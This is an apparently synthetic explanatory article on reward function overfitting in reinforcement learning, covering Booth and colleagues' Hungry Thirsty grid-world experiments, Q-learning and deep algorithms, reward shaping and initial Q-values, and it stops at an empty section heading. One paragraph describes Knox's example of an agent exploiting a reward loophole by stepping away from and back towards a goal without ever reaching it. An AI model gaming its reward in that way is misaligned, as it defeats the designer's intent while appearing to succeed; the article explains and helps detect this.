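# Reward overfitting in deep reinforcement learning compared with tabular Q-learning

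## Rewards, learning algorithms and the test problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make sequences of decisions by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Usually a person writes it, tests it with a learning algorithm, and edits it until the agent behaves well. Reward function overfitting occurs when the finished function suits the algorithm and settings the designer tested, but another function would have done better over a wider range of them. The term refers to the choice of reward function, not to the separate problem of a trained agent fitting a fixed reward too closely.

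Booth, Knox and colleagues ran the central experiments on reward overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They trained agents on a small grid world with tabular Q-learning, a 1989 algorithm that stores its estimates in a lookup table, and with three deep algorithms, DDQN, A2C and PPO, which use neural networks.

### Reward, return and task metric

At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The reward function then gives the agent the number $r(s, a, s')$. Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, the list of states and actions that followed one another. The learning algorithm looks for a policy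 with a high average discounted return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. A reward 16 steps away keeps 85% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$, but just under 3% at $\gamma = 0.8$. Although $\gamma$ is formally part of the problem definition, in practice people pick a value that lets their algorithm learn. Booth and colleagues therefore treat it as a hyperparameter, a setting the user chooses before training.

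The return depends on the reward function, so the designer cannot use it to judge whether that function was a good choice. This requires a task metric $M(\tau)$, a separate measure of what the designer cares about, such as whether a robot reached the door. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) made the same distinction in evolutionary terms. In their framework, a fitness function scores an agent's whole history, and the agent learns from a reward function, which may be quite different.

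The obvious reward function is the metric itself. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook recommends roughly this, saying that the reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how. But many metrics are sparse. If the agent gets 1 for success and 0 otherwise, an untrained agent may go a very long time without succeeding, and until it does, all actions look equally good. Designers therefore replace the metric with denser rewards that reward subgoals or penalize wasted time, so that most steps give the agent some information. This is called reward shaping. Booth and colleagues point out an example in Sutton and Barto's own textbook, where one agent gets a bonus on top of its reward to encourage exploration. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to shape a reward without changing the best policy, but improvised shaping typically lacks this guarantee.

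### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning works with action values. $Q(s, a)$ is an estimate of the discounted return that the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. The tabular version stores one such number for every pair of state and action, and after each step it rewrites exactly one of them. In the form that Singh and colleagues give, the update is

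$$Q_{t+1}(s_t, a_t) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_t(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \left[ r_t + \gamma \max_b Q_t(s_{t+1}, b) \right]$$

Here $Q_t(s_t, a_t)$ is the old estimate and $r_t$ is the reward just received. The term with the maximum is the highest current estimate among the actions $b$ available in the next state, and it estimates all future reward. The whole bracket is the target. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards that target.

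Suppose every entry starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.05, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the agent earns a reward of 1 by eating. The entry for eating on the food square rises to 0.05. The next time the agent steps onto the food square from the neighbouring square, which earns no reward, the entry for that move rises to 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.0025. The effect of the reward spreads backwards through the table in this way, one square per visit and much weaker at each square. This is an example of bootstrapping, in which an algorithm computes its targets from its own estimates.

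To find the food, the agent must sometimes take actions that have low estimates in its table. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives two conditions for a proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true optimal values. The table must hold a separate entry for each pair of state and action, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state. But the proof assumes unlimited experience. Over a few thousand episodes (complete runs of the task), two reward functions with the same best policy can still lead a Q-learning agent to behave very differently.

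### What changes when a network replaces the table

A table becomes impractical when there are too many states to visit one by one. Deep reinforcement learning computes the estimate $Q(s, a; \theta)$ with a neural network instead, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Learning then means nudging the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left( Y - Q(s, a; \theta) \right) \nabla_\theta Q(s, a; \theta)$$

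$Y$ is the same kind of target as before, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ gives the direction to move each weight to raise this estimate. But all states share the same weights, so correcting the estimate for one state-action pair also changes the estimates for others. For example, an update that raises the estimated value of eating on the food square can also raise it for the square next to it, where eating does nothing.

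This often helps, since the agent can form a reasonable estimate for a state it has never seen. But François-Lavet and colleagues warn that it can also cause large errors to build up in distant parts of the state-action space. The target also shifts, because it is computed from the weights that the algorithm is updating. The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning no longer applies, and learning may be slow or unstable.

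### DDQN, A2C and PPO

Double DQN (DDQN) learns action values, as Q-learning does. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which added two devices for stability. The agent keeps its recent steps in a replay memory and trains on random batches from it, so some of the data come from older versions of the policy. A second copy of the network, the target network, supplies the targets, and its weights $\theta^-$ are updated to match $\theta$ only at intervals. DQN's targets still tend to be too high because they use the maximum of several noisy estimates, and the highest estimate is likely to be too high by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) documented substantial overestimation by DQN in some Atari games and introduced DDQN, in which the current network picks the next action and the target network estimates its value.

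$$Y^{DDQN} = r + \gamma\, Q\left(s', \arg\max_a Q(s', a; \theta); \theta^-\right)$$

The cure is partial, according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), because DDQN still trains only one network. DDQN explores ε-greedily, like the tabular algorithm.

A2C, or advantage actor-critic, learns a policy directly. One network, the actor, turns a state into a probability for each action. Another, the critic, estimates $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. After a short stretch of play, the algorithm adds up the rewards, adds the critic's estimate for the final state, and subtracts its estimate for the starting state. The result approximates the advantage, $A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. The actor's weights then move in the direction of $A(s, a)\, \nabla \log \pi(s, a)$, which makes an action more likely if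 its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The algorithm learns from data generated by the current policy and keeps no replay memory. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) instead ran several actors in parallel, each updating shared weights asynchronously, and found that this stabilised training. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the parallel actors can follow different exploration policies. A2C is the version in which the actors update synchronously. It explores by sampling actions from its policy, and an entropy term in the training objective encourages exploration by favouring policies with more evenly spread probabilities.

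PPO, or proximal policy optimization, also has an actor, a critic and an entropy term. It differs from A2C mainly in how it limits the change that one batch of experience can make to the policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) lays out one iteration: run the current policy to collect fresh trajectories, estimate the advantages, then optimise the policy and the critic in an inner loop on that same data. Without some restraint, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) observes, the policy update would be far too large. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data, and maximises the average of

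$$\min\left( \rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\, A \right)$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, raising the probability of an action that started at 10% and has a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once the probability passes 12%. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clipping as an approximation to older trust-region methods that takes less computation than the second-order calculations those methods use to restrain the policy.

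Booth and colleagues ran the four algorithms with these standard settings, all at $\gamma = 0.99$:

| | Q-learning | DDQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Hidden units in the network | no network | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Data for an update | the latest step | batches of 128 from a replay memory of 5,000 | stretches of 20 steps | fresh trajectories, in batches of 80 |
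| Exploration | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.15, decaying | entropy coefficient 0.01 | entropy coefficient 0.01 |

The learning rate $\alpha$ has a different meaning in the first column than in the other three. In tabular Q-learning, it is the fraction of the distance to the target that a table entry moves in one update, while in the deep algorithms it scales a change to weights that all states share.

### The Hungry Thirsty grid world

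All four algorithms trained on the same task, Hungry Thirsty, which Booth and colleagues adapted from Singh and colleagues. The world is a square grid, 6 × 6 in the comparison of algorithms, with walls that block some moves. Food is in one corner and water in another, which allows 12 placements. Each agent gets a random placement that stays fixed throughout its training. An episode lasts 200 steps. On each step the agent moves one square in one of the four compass directions, eats, or drinks.

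Eating works only on the food square, and only if the agent is not thirsty. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. Drinking works only on the water square and removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% on each step. The state consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, but not the time left in the episode. The 6 × 6 grid therefore has at most 36 × 4 = 144 states, and with six actions the table has at most 864 entries. A problem this small doesn't need a neural network, which makes it convenient for comparing networks with a table.

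The best policy is to go to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to go to the food and eat. How well it can do depends heavily on where the food and water happen to be placed. On the 6 × 6 grid, they are 5 steps apart in the easiest placement and 16 in the hardest. An agent that drinks and walks straight to the food is still not thirsty when it arrives about 59% of the time in the easiest placement (0.9 to the fifth power) and about 19% of the time in the hardest.

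In the original version by Singh and colleagues, each agent ran for 75,000 steps that were not divided into episodes, and its moves sometimes failed, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

### The metric, the notation and the scores

The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry:

$$M(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{200} \mathbb{1}(\neg H \in s_t)$$

The symbol $\neg H$ means "not hungry", and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Every reward function in the study depends on hunger and thirst alone, so four numbers describe it completely. Booth and colleagues write them as [a, b, c, d]:

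- a is the reward when the agent is hungry and thirsty
- b is the reward when it is hungry only
- c is the reward when it is thirsty only
- d is the reward when it is neither

The metric, used as a reward function, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found for their version was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It penalizes the agent a little for being hungry and slightly more for being both hungry and thirsty, so quenching thirst raises the reward by 0.04 a step even before the agent finds food. No reward depends on position, so a designer can reward an agent for not being thirsty but not for walking towards the water.

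The agent receives the third reward, c, only when it is sated and thirsty, which happens only if thirst returns on the same step that it eats. Under these rules, it receives d on roughly nine in ten sated steps and c on the rest.

Booth and colleagues sum the metric over every training episode and then average over several independent trials, so published scores for Hungry Thirsty run into the tens or hundreds of thousands. In the experiments on Q-learning's discount factor and learning rate, which used 2,000 episodes, a score of 100,000 means an average of 50 sated steps out of 200 per episode. In the comparison of algorithms, which used 5,000 episodes, the same score means an average of only 20.

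A total of this kind combines the speed of learning with the quality of the final policy. An agent that never eats in its first 1,000 episodes and then has 100 sated steps in each of the next 1,000 scores 100,000, the same as an agent that has 50 in every episode. Exploration also lowers the total. With ε at 0.15 and six actions, a Q-learning agent takes an action other than the one it estimates to be best on about one step in eight until training ends, while DDQN's share of random actions shrinks during training.

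Some of the published intervals begin below zero, including one from −2,471 to 12,798, although an agent cannot be sated for a negative number of steps. The intervals are Hoeffding bounds, which contain the true average with a stated probability (90% here). Their width depends on the number of trials and the possible range of scores, not on how much the observed scores varied, so the lower end can fall below zero when the average is low.

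## What it means for a reward function to be overfit

Booth and colleagues define overfitting by comparing two reward functions across learning contexts. A learning context is an algorithm, its hyperparameter values and an environment, which is everything a person needs to train a policy except the reward function. Let $D$ be the whole range of contexts in which people might use a reward function, and $D_1$ the one or few in which the designer tested it. The reward function $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if some alternative $r_2$ exists for which

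$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D}}[M(\tau)]$$

The symbol $\pi_{r_1, D_1}$ stands for the policies trained with $r_1$ in the contexts $D_1$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of the task metric $M$ over their trajectories. In words, agents trained with $r_1$ do better than those trained with $r_2$ in the tested contexts, but worse on average over all contexts.

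Booth and colleagues adapted the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a program uses labelled examples to choose a rule, called a hypothesis. A hypothesis overfits its training examples if another hypothesis makes more errors on those examples but fewer on examples in general. In the adapted version, reward functions replace hypotheses, and learning contexts replace training and test data. A designer who tries ten reward functions with PPO and keeps the best one is therefore choosing among ten hypotheses using only one training example.

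Take two reward functions and three learners, with invented scores for the average number of sated steps per episode:

| | Q-learning | DDQN | PPO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 90 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Reward B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

Reward A is overfit to Q-learning because it scores higher than Reward B with that algorithm (90 to 70) but lower on average across the table (40 to 60). Reward B is not overfit to any algorithm in the table, because it scores higher than A on average as well as with DDQN and PPO. A designer who had tested both rewards with Q-learning and DDQN would have seen averages of 55 for A and 65 for B, and would have kept B.

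Whether a reward function counts as overfit also depends on which alternatives are available. If we add a reward C that scores 40, 80 and 90, an average of 70, reward B meets the definition too, because it does better than C with Q-learning but worse overall. The definition also sets no minimum gap, so a reward function can count as overfit even when the loss is trivial.

The inequalities also don't depend on how anyone chose $r_1$. An experiment that scores thousands of reward functions in several contexts can find many that meet the definition, even though no designer picked them. In the talk slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes such results as showing the potential for overfitting. Finding out whether designers actually choose these reward functions requires watching them work.

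### Other things that can overfit

An agent can overfit to flaws in its reward function, getting better at collecting reward in ways the designer didn't want while the reward function stays the same. Knox describes a grid world that gives a reward of 1 for every step towards a goal and 0 for any other step, without discounting. The agent gets another 1 each time it steps away and back again, so it can collect more reward by never reaching the goal. Knox suggests plotting the return from the shaped reward next to the true return during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent has probably found a loophole. Reward function overfitting needn't produce this pattern, because an agent that has learned nothing scores badly on both.

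A policy can also overfit to its training environments. An agent that always trained with food in the same corner may keep walking there after someone moves the food. Researchers can detect this by moving the food and running the old policy without further training. Tests for reward function overfitting instead train a new agent in every context. The environment is part of the context, so a reward function can be overfit to a small grid. Testing for this would involve measuring how well the reward function trains new agents on a larger grid.

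The closest parallel is hyperparameter tuning, where a person also makes a choice based on a few training runs. Eimer reports in *Hyperparameters in RL and How to Tune Them* that tuned settings performed up to eight times worse with new random seeds, even when the tuning had covered several seeds.

### Three hypotheses and a rank correlation

Booth and colleagues test three hypotheses, the last of which they consider the most worrying.

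The first hypothesis is that a reward function that is effective in one context can be ineffective in another. For example, it might be among the top 25% of reward functions with one algorithm and the bottom 25% with another. A single case is enough to confirm this, so Booth and colleagues assume that every algorithm they compare is generally capable of learning. Otherwise, they could confirm the hypothesis just by including a broken algorithm.

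The second hypothesis is that the best reward function in one context can differ from the best in another. Wherever this is true, there is some overfitting. Suppose A is the outright best with Q-learning and B is the outright best with PPO. Unless their averages over the two contexts are equal, the one with the lower average is overfit to the context where it was best. But the difference may be tiny. With thousands of candidates, the top few may be almost equally good, and luck in a handful of trials can decide which ranks first.

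A few odd reward functions could make both of these hypotheses true. The third hypothesis is that, across the whole set, the reward functions' rankings by score in each context are uncorrelated. If so, a designer could not use a reward function's rank with Q-learning to predict its rank with PPO.

To measure this, Booth and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose four reward functions rank A, B, C, D in one context and C, A, D, B in another. There are six pairs. A stays ahead of B, A ahead of D, and C ahead of D, while the other three pairs (A and C, B and C, B and D) swap places. Subtracting the swapped pairs from the unswapped ones and dividing by the total gives

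$$\tau = \frac{3 - 3}{6} = 0$$

If the second ranking had been B, A, C, D, only one pair would have swapped, and τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The variant in the study, $\tau_b$, also adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_c + n_d + t_1)(n_c + n_d + t_2)}}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, $n_d$ is the number that swap, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers that tie in only the first or only the second ranking. Booth and colleagues call two rankings uncorrelated if $\tau_b$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and weakly correlated if it is outside that range but between −0.2 and 0.2. Without ties, a value of 0.1 means that 55% of pairs keep their order and 0.2 means that 60% do, compared with an average of 50% if coin flips decided the order.

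Ranks are useful here because some algorithms score higher than others with almost any reward function, and τ doesn't depend on such differences. But it also doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two reward functions. If the agent learns nothing from nine in ten reward functions, their order is noise, and τ would be only about 0.19 even if the remaining tenth kept the same order and always ranked above the rest. So a low τ doesn't by itself show that the good reward functions changed order.

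The significance test assumes that the rankings are unrelated, which is also the third hypothesis. A small p-value is evidence against that assumption, but a large one can't confirm it, because the sample may be too small to reveal a correlation. Booth and colleagues therefore base their conclusion on the size of $\tau_b$.

### A changed optimum or harder learning

A reward function that worked in one context can fail in another for two reasons. Its optimal policy may change, so that even an agent that learns perfectly does the wrong thing. Or its optimal policy may stay the same, but the new learner takes longer to find it or never does.

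Changing the discount factor can change the optimal policy. Knox gives an example with two loops that start and end at the same junction. The first loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives rewards of 0 and then 2. Repeating the first loop forever yields a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, while repeating the second yields $2\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$. The first is therefore better when $\gamma$ is below 0.5, and the second is better when it is above 0.5.

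A change of environment can do the same. A participant in Booth and colleagues' study of human designers wrote the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] for Hungry Thirsty, which gives the agent 0.5 for each step it is hungry but not thirsty. The optimal policy is still to eat when the food and water are in adjacent corners. When they are in opposite corners, the optimal policy is to stay hungry and avoid thirst, because the agent would lose too much of that reward during a long walk back to the water while thirsty.

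Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy, as Knox points out. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length, as they do in a task that always lasts 200 steps. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, the added constant can make it worth ending early or stalling.

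On a small grid, value iteration can help show whether agents score badly because of the reward function or because of learning. It computes an approximately optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment, without trial-and-error learning. Booth and colleagues used it to find one policy for a candidate reward function and another for the task metric, and ran each for 100 test episodes. If the two policies scored the same on the metric, they called the reward function valid for that placement of food and water. If a reward function is valid for a new placement and agents still score badly there, the problem is learning.

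All four algorithms in the experiments use the same γ and the same grid, so each reward function has the same optimal policies for all of them (leaving aside the entropy term, which slightly changes what A2C and PPO maximise). Differences between algorithms must then come mainly from learning. The same is true when only the learning rate changes. When γ changes, differences may come from learning or from a change in the optimal policies.

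Knox would describe the last case a little differently, because he separates the discount factor that defines the problem from the one the algorithm uses. On that view, lowering γ in the algorithm changes which policy the agent looks for without changing the problem's optimal policy.

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguishes two goals for a reward function. The function should be invariant, meaning that it preserves the optimal policy, and informative, meaning that it helps the agent learn that policy quickly. Only informativeness depends on which agent is learning.

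### Optimal rewards for limited agents

The idea that the best reward function depends on the learner is older than the idea of overfitting one. Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward function for a given agent $A$ as the one that gives the highest average fitness over a set of environments:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A} \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

$\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions available for that agent, $h$ is the agent's lifetime history in a randomly drawn environment, and $F$ is the fitness function. Booth and colleagues' version is nearly the same, but it combines the agent and its environments into the learning context.

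The two studies differ in how they treat hyperparameters. Singh and colleagues tried each reward function with a range of learning rates and exploration rates and kept its best score, so a reward function that worked at only one learning rate could score as well as one that worked at many. This is a sensible way to find out how good a reward function can be, but it hides overfitting to hyperparameters. Their results still suggest that small changes to the reward function matter, since only reward functions with thirst penalties close to 0.04 per step, the value in their best one, beat the best reward function that ignored thirst.

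Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-chosen reward function makes up for a particular agent's limitations, such as shallow planning or a poor model of its environment. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. A worm could be up to eight steps away, so a bird that planned fewer steps ahead often found no reward in any of its plans and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in its current location, which made it search systematically. They chose the best bonus size separately for each planning depth.

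The bonus made no difference to a bird that didn't plan, because it moved at random whatever the reward. It also didn't help a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, because it already behaved optimally. It helped birds that planned fewer steps a lot, sometimes at least as much as two more steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent with no limits would never need a reward function that differs from the designer's objective. If they are right, the learning side of reward overfitting comes from the limits of particular learners, and a reward function that compensates for one learner's limits may be useless or harmful to a learner with different limits.

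But Sorg and colleagues also found a case where the best reward function hardly depended on the learner. The task was Acrobot, in which an agent swings a two-link arm until its tip passes a certain height. The agent used Q-learning with an approximate value function, and they varied how finely it divided up the possible positions and speeds. The best reward was about −0.1 plus the height of the tip at every resolution, although it didn't help at the coarsest one. This is a fairly easy test, because the search covered only two coefficients and the learners were all versions of the same algorithm. Still, it shows that fitting a reward function to one learner doesn't always make it worse for others.

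Reward functions were also moved between two environments while the agent stayed the same. In the dark room, the agent could not tell two dark squares apart, and in the windy environment, a fan blew it backwards. Its model of the world was wrong in both, and the best reward functions discouraged it from entering places it predicted badly. With the plain objective as its reward, the agent ate 0.034 worms per step in the windy environment. A reward function optimised for the dark room raised this to 0.078, compared with 0.081 for one optimised for the windy environment. The reward function probably transferred so well because both environments exposed the same weakness in the agent.

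Some later methods deliberately fit the reward to one learner and keep adjusting it. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, set out to improve the reward function during the agent's lifetime. In one of Devidze's methods, a teacher revises the rewards as the learner's policy changes. Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between fitting a reward function to the performance metric, using data from recent policies, and using that reward function to improve the policy. A reward function made this way can be excellent for its own learner but of little use to others, which is a problem only if someone reuses it.

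### Which contexts count

The definition compares averages over $D$, so it requires choosing which contexts $D$ contains and how much weight each gets. The invented table above weights the three learners equally. If 80% of users ran Q-learning and 10% ran each of the others, reward A would average 75 and reward B 67. Reward A would no longer be overfit, but reward B would be overfit to DDQN, because it does better than A with DDQN and worse overall. With the same scores, the overfit reward changes from A to B once Q-learning's share passes two thirds.

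It also isn't obvious what should count as a different context. A lecture by Wu (2024) on evaluating reinforcement learning lists network architecture, inherited code, code-level optimisations and random seeds among the things that can affect results. Two implementations of PPO may therefore be different learners for this purpose. Wu's code-level optimisations include reward scaling, and Knox warns that some algorithms clip rewards to a fixed range. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a crash becomes no larger than the reward of 1 for arriving. The agent then learns from a different reward function than the one the designer wrote.

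Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition treats the tested contexts as a sample from $D$ but ignores the order in which designers try them. They suspect that someone who has just tested a reward function with one algorithm is more likely to change the hyperparameters next than to switch algorithms. If so, the tests are not independent. Five successful runs of PPO at different learning rates are weaker evidence about DDQN than successful runs with five algorithms picked at random.

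## How reward values affect tabular Q-learning

Adding the same number to every reward does not change the best policy for Hungry Thirsty, because every episode lasts 200 steps. But it can determine whether a Q-learning agent finds that policy before training ends. This effect comes from the Q-table's initial values.

### A constant added to every reward

Suppose two agents learn from the same sequence of steps. One receives the reward $r$. The other receives $r + c$, where $c$ is a constant, and every entry in its table starts higher than the first agent's by $k = c/(1-\gamma)$. On the first step, the second agent's target is

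$$(r + c) + \gamma \max_b \left[ Q(s', b) + k \right] = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s', b) + (c + \gamma k)$$

Since $k(1-\gamma) = c$, the last bracket equals $k$, so the second agent's target is higher by $k$. Its old entry is also higher by $k$, so its updated entry is too, and the same holds at every later step. The two agents therefore always rank the actions in the same order. With ε-greedy exploration and the same random draws, they behave identically.

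Designers who add a constant $c$ to every reward rarely adjust the initial Q-values to match. If the table still starts at zero, the agent behaves as if it had the original rewards and a table that starts at $-c/(1-\gamma)$. Adding a positive constant therefore has the same effect as starting the table lower. At $\gamma = 0.99$, subtracting 1 from every reward has the same effect as starting every entry at 100 instead of 0.

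Initial Q-values that are high relative to the rewards encourage the agent to explore. If every step earns −1 and the table starts at zero, the value of the first action the agent tries in a state drops to −0.05 (at $\alpha = 0.05$), while the values of the other five actions stay at zero. The agent therefore prefers one of those five the next time it is in that state. If every step earns +1 instead, the first action's value rises to 0.05, and the agent repeats that action until it happens to choose a different one at random, even if the action was walking into a wall. Researchers call the first case optimistic initialisation and the second pessimistic initialisation.

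Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, tested Q-learning in a maze where the agent earned +1 at the far corner and nothing elsewhere. Subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning much faster and worked better than a standard exploration method that rewards the agent for visiting rarely seen states. That method can raise the estimate for a state only after the agent has been there, whereas subtracting a constant makes the table's initial values optimistic, so untried actions are attractive from the start.

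The equivalence holds only if every update includes an estimate of future reward. At the end of an episode, many implementations use the last reward alone as the target, so the shift changes that target by $c$ instead of $c/(1-\gamma)$. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that Sun and colleagues left this out, and that a constant shift can change the optimal policy when some actions end the episode.

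In Hungry Thirsty no action ends the episode early, but Booth and colleagues don't state how their update treats step 200 or what values the table starts with. The calculations below assume that the table starts at zero and that every update includes the next state's estimated value. If step 200 were treated as terminal, about one update in 200 would omit that value. A constant reward of −1 would then be worth roughly −67 at $\gamma = 0.99$ instead of −100, and −4.9 at $\gamma = 0.8$ instead of −5. That would weaken the effects described here without reversing them.

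### Potential-based shaping

A constant shift is a special case of a more general method. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to each reward the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory of $n$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so the discounted sum of these additions is $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. An agent that steps towards a goal and back therefore gains nothing, unlike the agent in Knox's example, which could collect reward forever by doing so. The optimal policy stays the same whatever potential the designer chooses. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the rewards, apart from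 multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

A potential for Hungry Thirsty might be 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent would earn an extra 0.99 for drinking, lose 0.01 on every step it stayed free of thirst, and lose 1 when thirst returned. Reward functions of the form [a, b, c, d] can't express these adjustments. If b is greater than a, the agent earns the difference again on every step it isn't thirsty, which is why some of these functions make it optimal to stay at the water.

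Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-table. Suppose one learner gets the shaping rewards, and another gets none but starts with its entries for each state higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amount at every update. The proof is the one above for a constant, with $\Phi(s)$ in place of the constant. All the actions in a state start higher by the same amount, so any policy that depends only on differences between their values is unaffected, including ε-greedy exploration. For small problems, Wiewiora advises putting the potential in the initial table and leaving the rewards unchanged.

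Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, but it can make learning much slower, as any bad set of starting values can. Wiewiora notes that when an agent has to find a goal, the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem if its starting values are below the optimal ones. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially.

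Müller and Kudenko worked out that if all entries start at $Q_{init}$, the first update raises an entry when the shaped reward is greater than $(1-\gamma) Q_{init}$ and lowers it when the reward is smaller. With a table of zeros, only the sign of the shaped reward matters. They tested this on a 25 × 25 grid with the ideal potential, the true optimal value of every state, so each optimal action gets a shaped reward of exactly zero and each mistake gets a negative one. Even so, an agent whose table started at 1 failed to converge in 100,000 training steps, because it had to try every action, possibly several times, before it could tell which was best. An agent that started at −1 also failed, because its first mistakes raised their own entries and it kept repeating them. A table of zeros converged fast but took a long time to settle, and a slightly pessimistic start, 0.01 from zero, fixed that.

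So the same shaped reward can work or fail depending on the initial values, which are part of the learning context. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier work that how fast ε-greedy agents learn depends on how optimistic their initial values are relative to the potential. It also calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, but they are easy to meet with a lookup table in a task that never ends.

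### Action gaps and shorter horizons

Once the agent has tried each action a few times, learning speed depends less on initial values and more on how clearly the rewards separate good actions from bad ones. To study this, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only about 5,000 had the intended optimal policy. They trained Q-learning agents on those for 10,000 steps each and counted the steps on which the agent's highest-rated action was the right one. The counts varied widely, although all of these functions would eventually lead to the same behaviour.

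They proposed two properties to explain the differences. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. When the gap is small, estimation errors can easily obscure which action is best. The subjective discount is the lowest value to which one can reduce the discount factor $\gamma$ before the optimal policy first changes. A reward function with a low subjective discount lets an agent choose well while looking only a few steps ahead.

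Sowerby and colleagues wrote a linear program that finds rewards with a large action gap at a given subjective discount. On the textbook grid, the usual rewards are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The program's rewards (−0.0223, +0.6119 and −1) raised the number of correct choices in 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364. Agents learned fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not the lowest one.

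On a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end and $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 at the goal gave an action gap of 0.0024. A penalty of 1 per step raised the gap to 0.0485 and made learning much faster. The penalty also makes a Q-table initialized to zero optimistic, and both this optimism and the larger action gap favor faster learning. Adding subgoals helped only when their rewards were chosen well. Rewards that rose towards the goal sped up learning. A constant reward of −0.7 at every third state, slightly better than the −1 elsewhere, made learning slower than it was with no subgoals.

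Based on these results, Sowerby and colleagues advise designers to penalize each step. But Booth and colleagues point out that nearly all of these tests used a single Q-learning algorithm with fixed settings. Learning speed may depend on the combination of reward function and learner, so a step penalty that helps in one setting may do harm in another.

### The sweep of 5,196 reward functions

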